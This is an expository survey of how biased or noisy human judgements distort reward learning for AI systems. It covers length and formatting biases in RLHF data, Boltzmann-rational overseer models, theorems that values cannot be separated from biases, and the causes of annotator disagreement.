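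Often only some of the judgements are biased. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through this case for annotators whose state of mind changes under stressful conditions. They suggest that people who label distressing material for long periods may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. Let p be the probability that an annotator would normally pick the comforting answer, f the share of judgements made under strain, and δ the amount by which strain raises that probability. The comforting answer then wins p + fδ of the time, and the fitted reward gap in its favor grows by

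Δr = ln[(p + fδ) / (1 − p − fδ)] − ln[p / (1 − p)]

If strain affects 20% of judgements and adds 15 percentage points to each, the comforting answer's win rate in an evenly matched pair rises from 50% to 53%, and Δr is 0.12 units. Training then multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by e^(Δr/τ), where τ is the weight of the drift penalty. This factor is 1.13 when τ is 1 and 3.3 when τ is 0.1. The same three points have a larger effect on a lopsided pair. Raising a win rate from 90% to 93% adds 0.39 units, which multiplies the odds by 49 when τ is 0.1.

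Averaging doesn't remove this shift. Shared working conditions can also make annotators' judgements correlated, which doesn't change the average shift but makes it harder to measure. If annotators work in groups of n and the correlation between judgements within a group is ρ, dividing the number of annotators by 1 + (n − 1)ρ gives the equivalent number of independent annotators. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

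Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the effect of strain as a hypothesis. The evidence that annotators work under strain comes mainly from content moderation, and the size of any effect on real preference data is unknown. But their algebra applies to a consistent shift from any cause.

### Biases in real judgements

A preference for longer answers is among the easiest biases to measure. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write legal documents at three levels of quality and asked practising lawyers to compare them. The better document was almost always longer. To separate quality from length, the researchers had the model lengthen the weaker document until it exceeded the better one by roughly the margin by which it had been shorter, and 12 of the lawyers judged the pairs again. Over 300 judgements, the share favoring the better document fell from 70.3%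 to 43.7%.

We can work out what a reward model would learn from these results by treating them as win rates for a single pair. A win rate of 70.3% implies a gap of 0.86 units, and 43.7% implies −0.25. If the effects of quality and length add up, quality is worth 0.30 units and being longer is worth 0.56. Yang and colleagues do a similar calculation in percentage points and associate about 66% of the better documents' original advantage with length, with a confidence interval of about 44% to 94%. They warn that this may not all be bias, because a longer document can contain more useful analysis.

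The effect is much smaller in some other data. In the dataset examined in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. The effect also seems to depend on the language and the question people are asked. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for AI judges, people preferred longer answers most often in Hindi, choosing them 85.6% of the time when judging relevance. The bias may matter most where length is a poor guide to what the developer cares about. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers in comparisons on clinical cases were systematically longer, but preference scores were negatively associated with ratings on safety-critical criteria.

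Layout and vocabulary can also sway judgements. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset that developers use to train reward models. When only one answer used a structured format such as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Structured answers may have been better on average. If they weren't, this preference would add 0.64 units to the reward for structure, enough to multiply the odds of a structured answer by about 600 when τ is 0.1.

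Jargon can make an answer seem more expert than it is, so its effect partly indicates what a confident tone might do. Anchoring, in which an early impression pulls later judgements toward it, could cause a similar error if annotators always saw one kind of answer first. *PRIMEAPE* found a related order effect in AI judges, which on average favored the answer shown first for every criterion and language, but this doesn't show how strongly people anchor.

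A reward model may also exaggerate the biases in its training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to add one feature at a time, such as jargon or vagueness, and compared reward models' choices with the majority vote of three people. Across five features, a feature's presence had a correlation of −0.12 with people's preferences and +0.36 with a strong reward model's. For jargon and vagueness, reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half the pairs. The algebra above assumes that the reward model fits its data perfectly and so copies the annotators' bias exactly. A real network can rely on an easily detected feature more heavily than the annotators did.

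### Repeated mistakes are not independent

In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner infers the reward from the series of actions an overseer takes when demonstrating a task. The usual overseer model is again Boltzmann rationality, which treats mistakes at different steps as independent. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, illustrate the problem with this assumption using the example of a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the best, but the person takes route A four days in a row. A Boltzmann model that knows the rewards still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats the four choices as independent mistakes.

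A learner that doesn't know the rewards will make a different mistake. Suppose there are only two routes, B is 1 unit better than A, β is 1, and the person takes A four days in a row. If the learner treats each day as an independent choice, it calculates the probability of this as 26.9% to the fourth power, or 0.5%, and almost rules out the true reward. But if the person chose a habit once, by the same formula, and then kept to it, the four days reflect only one decision. The probability of seeing A every day is then 26.9%, however many days the learner watches, so the true reward remains plausible.

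Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative applies the Boltzmann rule to whole policies. The probability that a person follows policy π is proportional to e^(βJ(π)), where J(π) is the policy's average total reward. Observing a few of the person's actions shifts probability toward policies that would have produced them, so the model predicts that the person's mistakes will recur.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, Boltzmann rationality predicted people's moves no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate many other human players, although it adapted to each person within a single game of less than three minutes. The reward was known in these tests. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if Boltzmann rationality can't explain behavior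 even when the reward is known, it can't recover the right reward from behavior alone, but they left reward learning with their own model to future work.

### Known biases can be informative

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how bias affects reward learning by simulating biased people whose true rewards they knew. A rational planner values each action by its immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows, discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1. They altered one part of this calculation at a time. Lowering γ makes the simulated person short-sighted, inflating the probability of good outcomes makes them optimistic, and giving losses extra weight makes them loss-averse.

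They tried these biases in 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with 10 states, two actions and 64 candidate reward functions. The learner knew which bias the person had and how strong it was. With 30 observed steps, the learner did better with a biased person than with a perfectly rational one for at least one strength of every type of bias except the one based on loss aversion. Many other strengths made learning harder.

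Their driving example shows how a mistake can be informative. A driver wants to merge into a lane between two slower cars while keeping up speed, and the learner must infer which of four possible weights the driver puts on speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whichever weight is true. One who plans only three or five steps ahead leaves the road to overtake if speed matters enough, and merges otherwise. The learner was scored by average log loss, which is lower when it gives the true weight more probability. Its loss was equivalent to giving the true weight a 50% probability for the most short-sighted driver and 25% for the most far-sighted, which is no better than guessing among the four.

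Random error can be informative for the same reason. A perfectly rational person always picks the better of two options, so their choices don't show how much better it is. A Boltzmann-rational person's repeated choices do, if β is known, as in the earlier example of 73 votes out of 100.

These benefits depend on having the right overseer model. When Chan and colleagues' learner instead assumed that every biased person was Boltzmann-rational, its results were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the person's behavior. The choice of overseer model also affected the results much more than the differences among the biases did. For example, a short-sighted person in a grid heads for a small reward nearby because a large one farther away is beyond their planning horizon. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one, and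 it becomes more confident as it sees more of the same behavior.

The learner's model of the overseer did not have to be exact to help. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed planning horizon, did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness. All this evidence comes from simulations, most of them very small.

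### What a better β can repair

Chan and colleagues set β to 10 for the Boltzmann learner, so some of the damage may have come from overestimating β rather than from ignoring the bias. Ghosal and colleagues provide a partial check. Their method fits β to feedback about known rewards, and they also tested it on simulated people with three of these biases, comparing the fitted β with the default of 1 and with a learner that knew the exact bias.

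Fitting β reduced regret when the simulated person was short-sighted or cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, but not when the person was optimistic. Even where it helped, the learner that was given the bias often did much better.

A single rationality parameter can't represent an error that has a direction. In the earlier example, the wrong answer came out 1 unit ahead in the polished pairs. Changing β rescales that lead but can't reverse it. Calibrating β could make the error larger. Suppose the developer fitted β to the same mixture of polished and plain pairs, knowing that every true gap was 1 unit. Right answers won 63.9% of the time overall, so the fitted β would be 0.57. A reward network trained with that β would then give the wrong answer a lead of 1.75 units in the polished pairs.

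A lower β can still help a learner with little data by making it more cautious, but that was not enough when Ghosal and colleagues' simulated people were optimistic. The best-fitting β then varied widely between reward functions, so a value calibrated on known rewards was unreliable for an unknown one. For some strengths of optimism, no combination of β and reward function reproduced the behavior well. Strong short-sightedness was also difficult because, although the Boltzmann model could fit the behavior closely, many different reward functions fitted it about equally well.

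Ghosal and colleagues also tested the method on seven people, whose biases were unknown. The participants had trouble demonstrating a route because the controls were slippery, but could easily compare two routes. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people already answered almost perfectly.

### Which mismatches the Boltzmann model tolerates

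Skalse and Abate ask which kinds of misspecification would still let a learner with unlimited data infer a usable reward. The weaker of their two standards requires the learned reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

By the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model requires only that the person has some chance of taking every action and that the best action in each situation is the most likely one. The other probabilities can be anything. When there are two options, random flips meet this condition if the probability of a flip is below one half. The taste for polish does not meet it, because the person is most likely to choose the wrong option in a polished pair.

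By the stronger standard, the model is robust only to a wrong value of β. Suppose an overseer choosing among three summaries picks the best 60% of the time, the worst 25% and the middle one 15%. A Boltzmann learner will identify the best summary but score the worst above the middle one. If the policy can't produce the best summary, the learned reward will favor the worst.

| How the person really chooses | Same best policies? | Same ranking of all policies? |
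|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational, with a different β | Yes | Yes |
| Best action most likely, other probabilities arbitrary | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Boltzmann-rational, with a different discount factor | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Boltzmann-rational, with wrong beliefs about what actions lead to | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

The last two rows follow from a more general theorem, which covers most natural overseer models as well as Boltzmann rationality. Consider a choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 in ten steps. With a true discount factor of 0.99, the delayed reward is worth 1.81 today, so waiting is better. A short-sighted person with a discount factor of 0.9 values it at only 0.70 and usually takes the immediate reward. Suppose a learner knows β and the size of the immediate reward, but assumes the person's discount factor is 0.99. It will infer that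 the delayed reward is 0.77 instead of 2. A policy trained on that estimate would not wait even one step for the delayed reward.

Skalse and Abate found the result on discounting surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor rather arbitrarily. The result has exceptions if the learner can rule out most reward functions in advance. For example, if only one event in the environment carries reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best, so getting it wrong does no harm.

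These theorems concern exact agreement. Skalse and Abate expect that a nearly correct discount factor would give a learned reward with similar best policies, but they did not analyze that case. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) later examined how sensitive the method is.

### When the overseer model is nearly right

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a small error in the overseer model can cause a large error in the learned reward. They describe a reward function by a list of numbers θ, with θ* for the true values and θ̂ for the values the learner infers. They measure the error in the overseer model with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the actions the person takes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the person's probability for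 the action to the model's. It is zero when the two agree exactly.

One of their theorems shows that the damage can be severe. It applies to problems where actions vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any such problem, any dataset, any assumed model and any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a possible person for whom

‖θ̂ − θ*‖² > ½ max ‖θ − θ′‖²

The left side is the squared distance between the learned and true values, and the maximum on the right is the largest squared distance between any two candidates. The person stays within the limit for every situation and reward function, and each action in the dataset is the one they were most likely to take.

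The proof starts with a person who behaves exactly as the model assumes. It then adds a narrow spike of extra probability around each action in the dataset, but only for the case where the true reward is θ*. Narrowing the spikes brings the divergence between the person's behavior and the model as close to zero as desired. The learner's model leaves out the spikes, so the learner infers a different reward function from the observed actions.

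Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the construction places the person's bias exactly on the observed actions. Also, when the spikes are extremely narrow, the person rarely acts inside them, so nearly every dataset they produced would differ from the one in the theorem. The result resembles adversarial corruption more than ordinary human bias.

Their more hopeful theorem assumes that both the person's true behavior and the learner's model are strongly log-concave. In that case, the expected error is bounded:

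average of ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The averages are over the datasets the person might produce and the situations the person encounters. Halving the model's divergence from the person also halves the bound on the squared error.

Log-concavity restricts how the probability of an action can change as the reward changes. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla. Raising the reward for chocolate should never make that person switch to vanilla. More precisely, a graph of the logarithm of an action's probability against θ must curve downward everywhere by at least the constant c. Such a graph has at most one peak, so an action can't become less likely and then more likely again as θ rises.

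The condition can fail even for sensible behavior. Suppose the value of moving up in a grid is the larger of θ and 10 − θ, and the alternative is worth 6. Moving up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6. If the learner sees the person move up, both low and high values of θ explain the move well, and a small error in the model could shift the learner's estimate from one to the other.

The bound can be weak even when the condition holds. For a single comparison under the standard formula, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the choice. It falls from 0.25 when the two answers have equal reward to 0.045 when their rewards differ by 3, so 2/c is at least 44 if reward gaps can be that large.

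A more serious weakness is that the bound relies on an average. Suppose the only unknown is the value of polish, which is truly 0 but which the overseer treats as 2 units, and that polished pairs make up 1% of the data. The divergence on each polished pair is 0.46, so the average over all pairs is less than 0.005. The overseer model looks almost perfect, yet the learned value of polish is wrong by 2 units. This doesn't violate the theorem's bound, because the other 99% of pairs contain no information about polish and so contribute no curvature. Strictly, the theorem's condition fails on those pairs, but the proof needs only the average curvature. That average is at most 0.002 here, so the bound on the squared error is at least 4.7, which is above the actual value of 4. A small average mismatch is therefore reassuring only if the data also test each part of the reward thoroughly.

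Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that particular biases can cause. For short-sightedness, the bound is proportional to the difference between the person's discount factor and the one the learner assumes. It is very loose for realistic values. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, a true discount factor of 0.98 and an assumed one of 0.99, the bound is 200, far above the divergence of 0.46 that was enough to reverse the polished pairs.

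In their experiments, the errors were much smaller than in these worst cases. In three grid worlds, they simulated people who were short-sighted or underestimated the chance of slipping. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, they simulated people who misjudged the controls or were still learning. In each case, when the divergence was small, the error in the learned reward was also small.

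They then collected games from 10 real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the landing pad's position from a policy trained to imitate these players. It made large errors when it assumed near-optimal play, but the errors shrank steadily as the researchers mixed more of the players' actual behavior into the overseer model. In all of these experiments, the unknown part of the reward was a single number, so none of them tested a bias confined to a feature that rarely appears in the data.

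## Whether an overseer's biases can be learned together with their values

A learner with an accurate model of an overseer's biases can account for them, and Chan and colleagues found that even a roughly correct model often helps. But nobody has a complete list of human biases, so researchers have tried to infer biases and values from the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone can't separate the two, however much the learner observes.

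### Behavior as a planner applied to a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as two parts. A reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, a complete rule for what the person will do. The planner contains everything about how the person reasons, including skill, forgetfulness and biases. The learner's task is to infer R, but it can observe only π = p(R). To make the problem as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never come up.

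Even then, every reward function remains possible. For any R, there is a planner that ignores its input and always outputs π. Together they predict the person's behavior perfectly. Other pairs fit equally well:

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| p, with human skills and biases | R | They want roughly what they seem to want, and sometimes fail to get it |
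| −p, which does what p would do for the negated reward | −R | They want the opposite and always work against themselves |
| Always outputs π | 0 everywhere | They want nothing and act from habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | They want to do exactly what they do, mistakes included |

The anti-rational pair fits because its two minus signs cancel: −p applied to −R is p applied to R.

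The earlier example of polished answers has a milder form of the same problem. An overseer who acts as if polish were worth 2 units may value it at 0 and overrate it by 2, or may value it at 2 and have no bias. Any split that adds up to 2 predicts the same judgements, but only some imply that the policy should write polished answers.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the reversal of sign with a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds the last two tens, and Bob has been playing confidently. Alice calls, so the better hand wins the money. She may want the money and judge from the odds that Bob's hand is weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. In this situation the two rewards are exact opposites. Most observers could tell which one Alice has by watching her play when she knew Bob's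 cards, but they would be relying on many assumptions about how people think.

When the learner assumes a particular planner, the remaining ambiguity is limited. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out its exact extent for the most common models of behavior. Weaker assumptions leave more ambiguity. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes only that a person who is still learning has average regret that shrinks toward zero. Their behavior then reveals which action they prefer in each situation, but nothing general about how they rank the others. Also assuming Boltzmann rationality makes it possible to bound the error in the whole reward function.

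### Why the simplest explanation may not be the sensible one

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Suppose the simplest pair that fits a person's behavior π is a planner p and a reward R. A program that produces this pair needs only a short addition to output π, because it can run p on R. Another short addition turns π into a planner that always outputs π, paired with a reward of 0. This empty explanation is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest one. The same reasoning applies to the pair in which the person wants to do exactly what they do. Reversing the signs of both p and R also adds very little complexity.

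A slight difference in length could still matter, because under the usual simplicity rule each extra bit of program halves an explanation's prior probability. An explanation that is 10 bits longer starts out about 1,000 times less likely. If the sensible pair happened to be the simplest, the rule might favor it.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a sensible pair of biases and values isn't the simplest pair that fits the overseer's behavior. The sensible pair has to specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation, which the policy π alone does not reveal. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair must specify how much of each price came from anchoring, while the empty explanations can leave this out. People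 also disagree about what counts as rational, both between and within cultures, so picking out one version of rationality takes still more information.

This argument has a gap, because human behavior may come from something like a planner and a reward in the brain. If it does, the sensible pair might be the shortest way to write π down, and including the information about biases would add no length. Nobody knows the shortest program for a human being. But the result about reversed signs does not depend on this. Whether (p, R) or (−p, −R) is shorter can depend on details of the programming language, such as whether its command for finding a maximum is shorter than its command for finding a minimum. Choosing the language to favor R would assume that R is the correct reward.

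Machine learning systems penalize complicated functions through regularization rather than by searching for the shortest program. In a note introducing Armstrong's online version of the argument, Rohin Shah points out that the proof does not clearly extend to regularization, though he takes the proof as a sign that regularization would not be enough either.

### What a normative assumption adds

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs a normative assumption. *Normative assumptions*, a post on the same problem, defines this as an assumption that distinguishes between two planner-reward pairs that produce the same behavior. No observation can confirm it, so it forms part of the definition of what the person wants. Boltzmann rationality is a very strong normative assumption because it fixes the whole planner. People evidently share weaker ones. For example, almost everyone regards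 anchoring as a bias, rather than as evidence that people value paying prices that resemble their social security numbers.

One reader of Armstrong's online version suggested that a few obvious facts would be enough to identify a person's values. For example, someone who uses a kitchen knife to make a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves presumably did not want to be stabbed. Armstrong replied that any one reward function is easy to rule out, but so many remain that ruling out enough of them would amount to writing the right one by hand. The sandwich example also assumes that the person did what they wanted, which is the question in dispute.

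Knowing the true answers to some questions helps more. In the polished pairs, a developer who knows that the right answer is 1 unit better can work out from the overseer's choices that polish adds 2 units to the overseer's judgement of an answer, then subtract 2 units from that judgement for every polished answer. The known answers also rule out the anti-rational reading, as long as the overseer judges other questions in the same way.

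That condition may fail, because developers are most likely to know the answers to questions that are easy to check, and polish may mislead people least on those questions. If the overseer overrates polish by 3 units on questions they can't check, subtracting 2 leaves the right and wrong answers tied.

Assuming that people have the same biases in every task does not solve the problem by itself, because someone could be anti-rational in every task. Active experiments can help when the learner knows what kind of bias to look for. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies people who discount bad experiences that conflict with what they already believe. It proves that a series of interventions with zero reward can identify such a bias, assuming its general form is known.

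We could also ask people which of their choices they stand by. *Normative assumptions* gives the example of someone who receives either a sword or a phone at random, and says they are happy with the sword or unhappy with the phone. If we assume that people mean the regret they express, this person prefers the sword. They could still be anti-rational, because someone who wanted the sword and tried to lie about it, but always failed at lying, would say the same things. But if the person also repeatedly tries to get the sword, the anti-rational reading requires a planner that works properly for obtaining things and backwards for speaking. That planner is more complicated, so a preference for simplicity now favors the reading in which they mean what they say.

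But people also praise gifts out of politeness, and specifying when to believe them brings back much of the complexity that the assumption was meant to avoid. Developers could ask people which of their regrets are genuine, but people's answers can be unstable even after reflection. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which participants sometimes changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators failed to notice when researchers swapped their preferences. If an overseer agrees that they were wrong to favor polish, that is some evidence of a bias, but they might also have agreed to the opposite correction.

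### Early attempts to learn biases from data

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tried to infer preferences, false beliefs and one type of bias together. The bias was hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is a constant. If k is 1 per day, the person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth $55 now. But 30 days earlier, the same person would have preferred to wait for the $110, because $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23.

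In their simulated town, a person can eat at a vegetarian cafe or a donut store. Someone who sets out for the cafe without foreseeing temptation passes the donut store and gives in, while someone who foresees it takes a longer route to avoid the store. The algorithm calculates the probability of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, noise and discounting, given the person's movements.

In one test, a person chose donuts on two trips and the cafe on a third. When the algorithm allowed for hyperbolic discounting, it gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe. When it didn't, it inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the trip to the cafe only as noise.

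The algorithm could reach this conclusion because Evans and colleagues had given it a short list of possible biases and a range for each unknown quantity. The 59% figure also depended on the starting assumptions, and it rose when they made high noise less likely. To judge whether the inference was reasonable, the researchers asked 50 people, and 54% thought the person preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the true split could have been even. Agreement with human observers also shows only that the algorithm's assumptions match theirs.

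Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, dropped the list of biases and represented the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. They generated 8,000 demonstrations in small grids from each of 12 simulated people. Some were short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation, and half also made Boltzmann-style random errors. They assumed that each person planned the same way in every grid.

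Since that assumption alone doesn't determine the sign of the reward, Shah and colleagues tried two ways to add information. In one, they revealed the true rewards for 7,000 of the grids, trained the network to reproduce the person's behavior on those grids, and used it to infer the rewards in the remaining 1,000. In the other, they revealed no rewards. They first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together, on the assumption that people are close to optimal. They scored each method by the true reward an optimal planner would earn if it pursued the inferred reward.

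| How the learner obtained the planner | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed optimal behavior | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learned it from grids with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned it with the rewards, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned it with the rewards, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row comes close to demonstrating Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Without the optimal starting point, the learner found nearly useless rewards but was the best at predicting behavior, so a developer who chose a method by its predictions would have picked the one that learned the worst rewards. When the demonstrator was optimal, this learner predicted 72.4% of the demonstrator's moves in grids with rearranged walls, while no other method exceeded 63.6%.

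Shah and colleagues were pessimistic about learning biases because a neural network plans only approximately. When the demonstrator was optimal, inferring rewards with an exact planner earned 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with 86.9% for a network trained on known rewards. But when the demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational, and so made random errors, the exact planner earned only 8.7%, compared with 91.4% for the network. Shah and colleagues simulated all of the demonstrators, and they caution that real people may rely on different heuristics in different tasks.

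### Lowering β for judgements that look biased

Horter and colleagues take a more limited approach in their 2026 paper. Instead of learning how the overseer thinks, they ask a language model to estimate the probability D that the answer an annotator chose reflects a cognitive bias. They then set a separate rationality parameter for that comparison:

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

The logistic function is the σ in the standard formula, so β always lies between 0 and 1. The threshold θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k controls how sharply β falls as D passes θ. In the larger of the two experiments, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. With these values, a judgement with a D of 0.2 gets a β of 0.998, while one with a D of 0.6 gets 0.002 and has almost no effect on the reward model.

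Horter and colleagues used two collections of questions that psychologists and computer scientists had designed to provoke biases. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, including anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy. CogBias has about 30,000 test cases covering 30 biases, and the researchers used all of them except stereotyping. They reduced each question to two answers, the correct one and the one the bias favors. They then simulated biased annotators rather than having people label the pairs, creating three labels that favored the biased answer for every one that favored the correct answer.

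They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train Mistral-7B, a small open-weight language model, with GRPO. On CogBias, the trained model chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training and less than 2% after training with a fixed β. On BRU, it scored 49.2%, compared with 9% to 10% for a fixed β. This was 8.3 percentage points higher than before training, but that gain was not statistically significant with only 21 test questions. Training on CogBias did not significantly change the model's score on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness.

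The advantage persisted when they changed the proportion of biased labels in CogBias:

| Biased labels per correct label | Correct answers, β fixed at 1 | Correct answers, β lowered for suspected bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Lowering β gives a biased label less weight but does not reverse it. If a reward model starts out scoring the correct and biased answers equally, each label shifts the gap between their scores toward the answer it favors, in proportion to the label's β. With three biased labels and one correct label, the correct answer ends up scoring higher only if its label has more than three times the β of a biased one. If every label on a question is biased, no positive β makes the correct answer score higher, and a β of 0 discards the question. Reversing such labels would require a negative β, or an estimate of the bias that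 the learner could subtract.

This explains why a low fixed β did not help, since it weakens correct and biased labels equally. It also explains why accuracy on BRU was 9.4%, no better than with a fixed β, when Horter and colleagues based β only on whether a question was likely to provoke bias and ignored which answer the annotator chose. When they based β only on the chosen answer, accuracy was 54.6%.

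The threshold's position also matters. With the CogBias settings, if D is 0.35 for the correct label and 0.45 for each of three biased labels, the correct label gets about 4.5 times the weight of each biased one, enough to outweigh all three. If the values are 0.2 and 0.3, the weights are nearly equal and the three biased labels outweigh the correct one. Horter and colleagues chose k and θ using validation data that marked which answers were correct.

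The detector also required outside information about which direction counted as a mistake. On CogBias, they used Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was unreliable for some biases. They gave it 20 labeled examples of each bias, 580 in total, and reversed its scores for biases where it tended to point the wrong way. The labels supplied information that Armstrong and Mindermann had shown behavior can't supply, namely how to choose between a reading and its opposite.

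BRU needed no such calibration, because ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking rated the biased answer as more biased in 98.0% of pairs. The missing assumption came from the detector, which had presumably learned from human writing which judgements people regard as mistakes. A developer with such an accurate detector could also train directly on its choices. Horter and colleagues compared their method only with fixed and random values of β and with the untrained model, so their results don't show whether the annotators' labels added anything to the detector's choices.

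The policy's improvement on each bias closely tracked the detector's accuracy on it. Compared with a fixed β, correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases in CogBias on which the detector was more than 85% accurate, but by at most 1 point for the four on which it was less than 55% accurate. A detector that shares the annotators' bias will therefore leave that bias in place.

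Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They defend it for errors that psychologists have studied for decades, and many of their test questions have answers that follow from logic or probability. An exhausted annotator's preference for comforting replies can't be checked against such answers. The annotator's choices fit both a high D, under which the preference is a bias, and a low D, under which it is a value.

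## When annotators disagree

Comparing several people's choices might help show which preferences are biases, if one person's choices can't. When annotators judge the same pair and disagree, some of them must have made a mistake, read the task differently, wanted something different or had no real preference, but the developer sees only the votes, not what caused the split.

### What a split vote could mean

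Suppose 100 annotators compare a detailed answer with a brief one, and 60 choose the detailed one. The standard formula converts this vote into a reward gap of 0.41 units, on the assumption that everyone slightly prefers the detailed answer and 40 people chose the brief one by mistake. Other causes could produce the same vote, and a model with one reward and random error can represent only some of them.

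| Why some annotators dissented | Can one reward plus random error represent it? |
|---|---|
| They were careless | Yes, as a constant chance of a flipped label |
| They overrate some feature, such as brevity | No. The learned reward absorbs part of the bias |
| The task was unclear and they read it differently | No. One score mixes the answers to two questions |
| They want different things | No. One score mixes two sets of values |
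| They had no preference | Yes if they guessed, no if they followed the wording or layout |

How developers should handle disagreement depends on its cause. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classes disagreement caused by inattention, unclear guidelines and mistakes as noise, which developers can reduce by fixing the task. It classes disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experiences as signal, which developers should record and study.

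Asking annotators the same question twice can help separate random noise from stable differences between them. If every annotator independently has a 60% chance of choosing the detailed answer each time, only about 52% will give the same answer twice. If 60 of 100 annotators firmly prefer detail and the other 40 firmly prefer brevity, nearly all will repeat their answer. But repeating the question can't distinguish whether those 40 have a different taste or a constant bias.

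### What annotators disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets of human judgements about language models' answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four annotators, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, each judged by three to five. They counted a pair as split if annotators favored different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were split, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of the split pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories, grouped into four classes.

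| Class | What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Which reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusing because the model says it is unable | 4% | 4% |
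| Refusals | Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements and broken output | 14% | 24% |

A split can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, technical depth and unclear requests influenced over 75% of the disagreements, and that most came from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. Their classification was somewhat uncertain, since three of them agreed only moderately when they classified the same 50 splits from each dataset (Cohen's κ was about 0.6, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

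The categories also describe what annotators disagreed about without establishing whether anyone was mistaken. An annotator who always picks the longer answer may like detail, or may have the kind of length bias that Yang and colleagues tried to isolate in lawyers' judgements.

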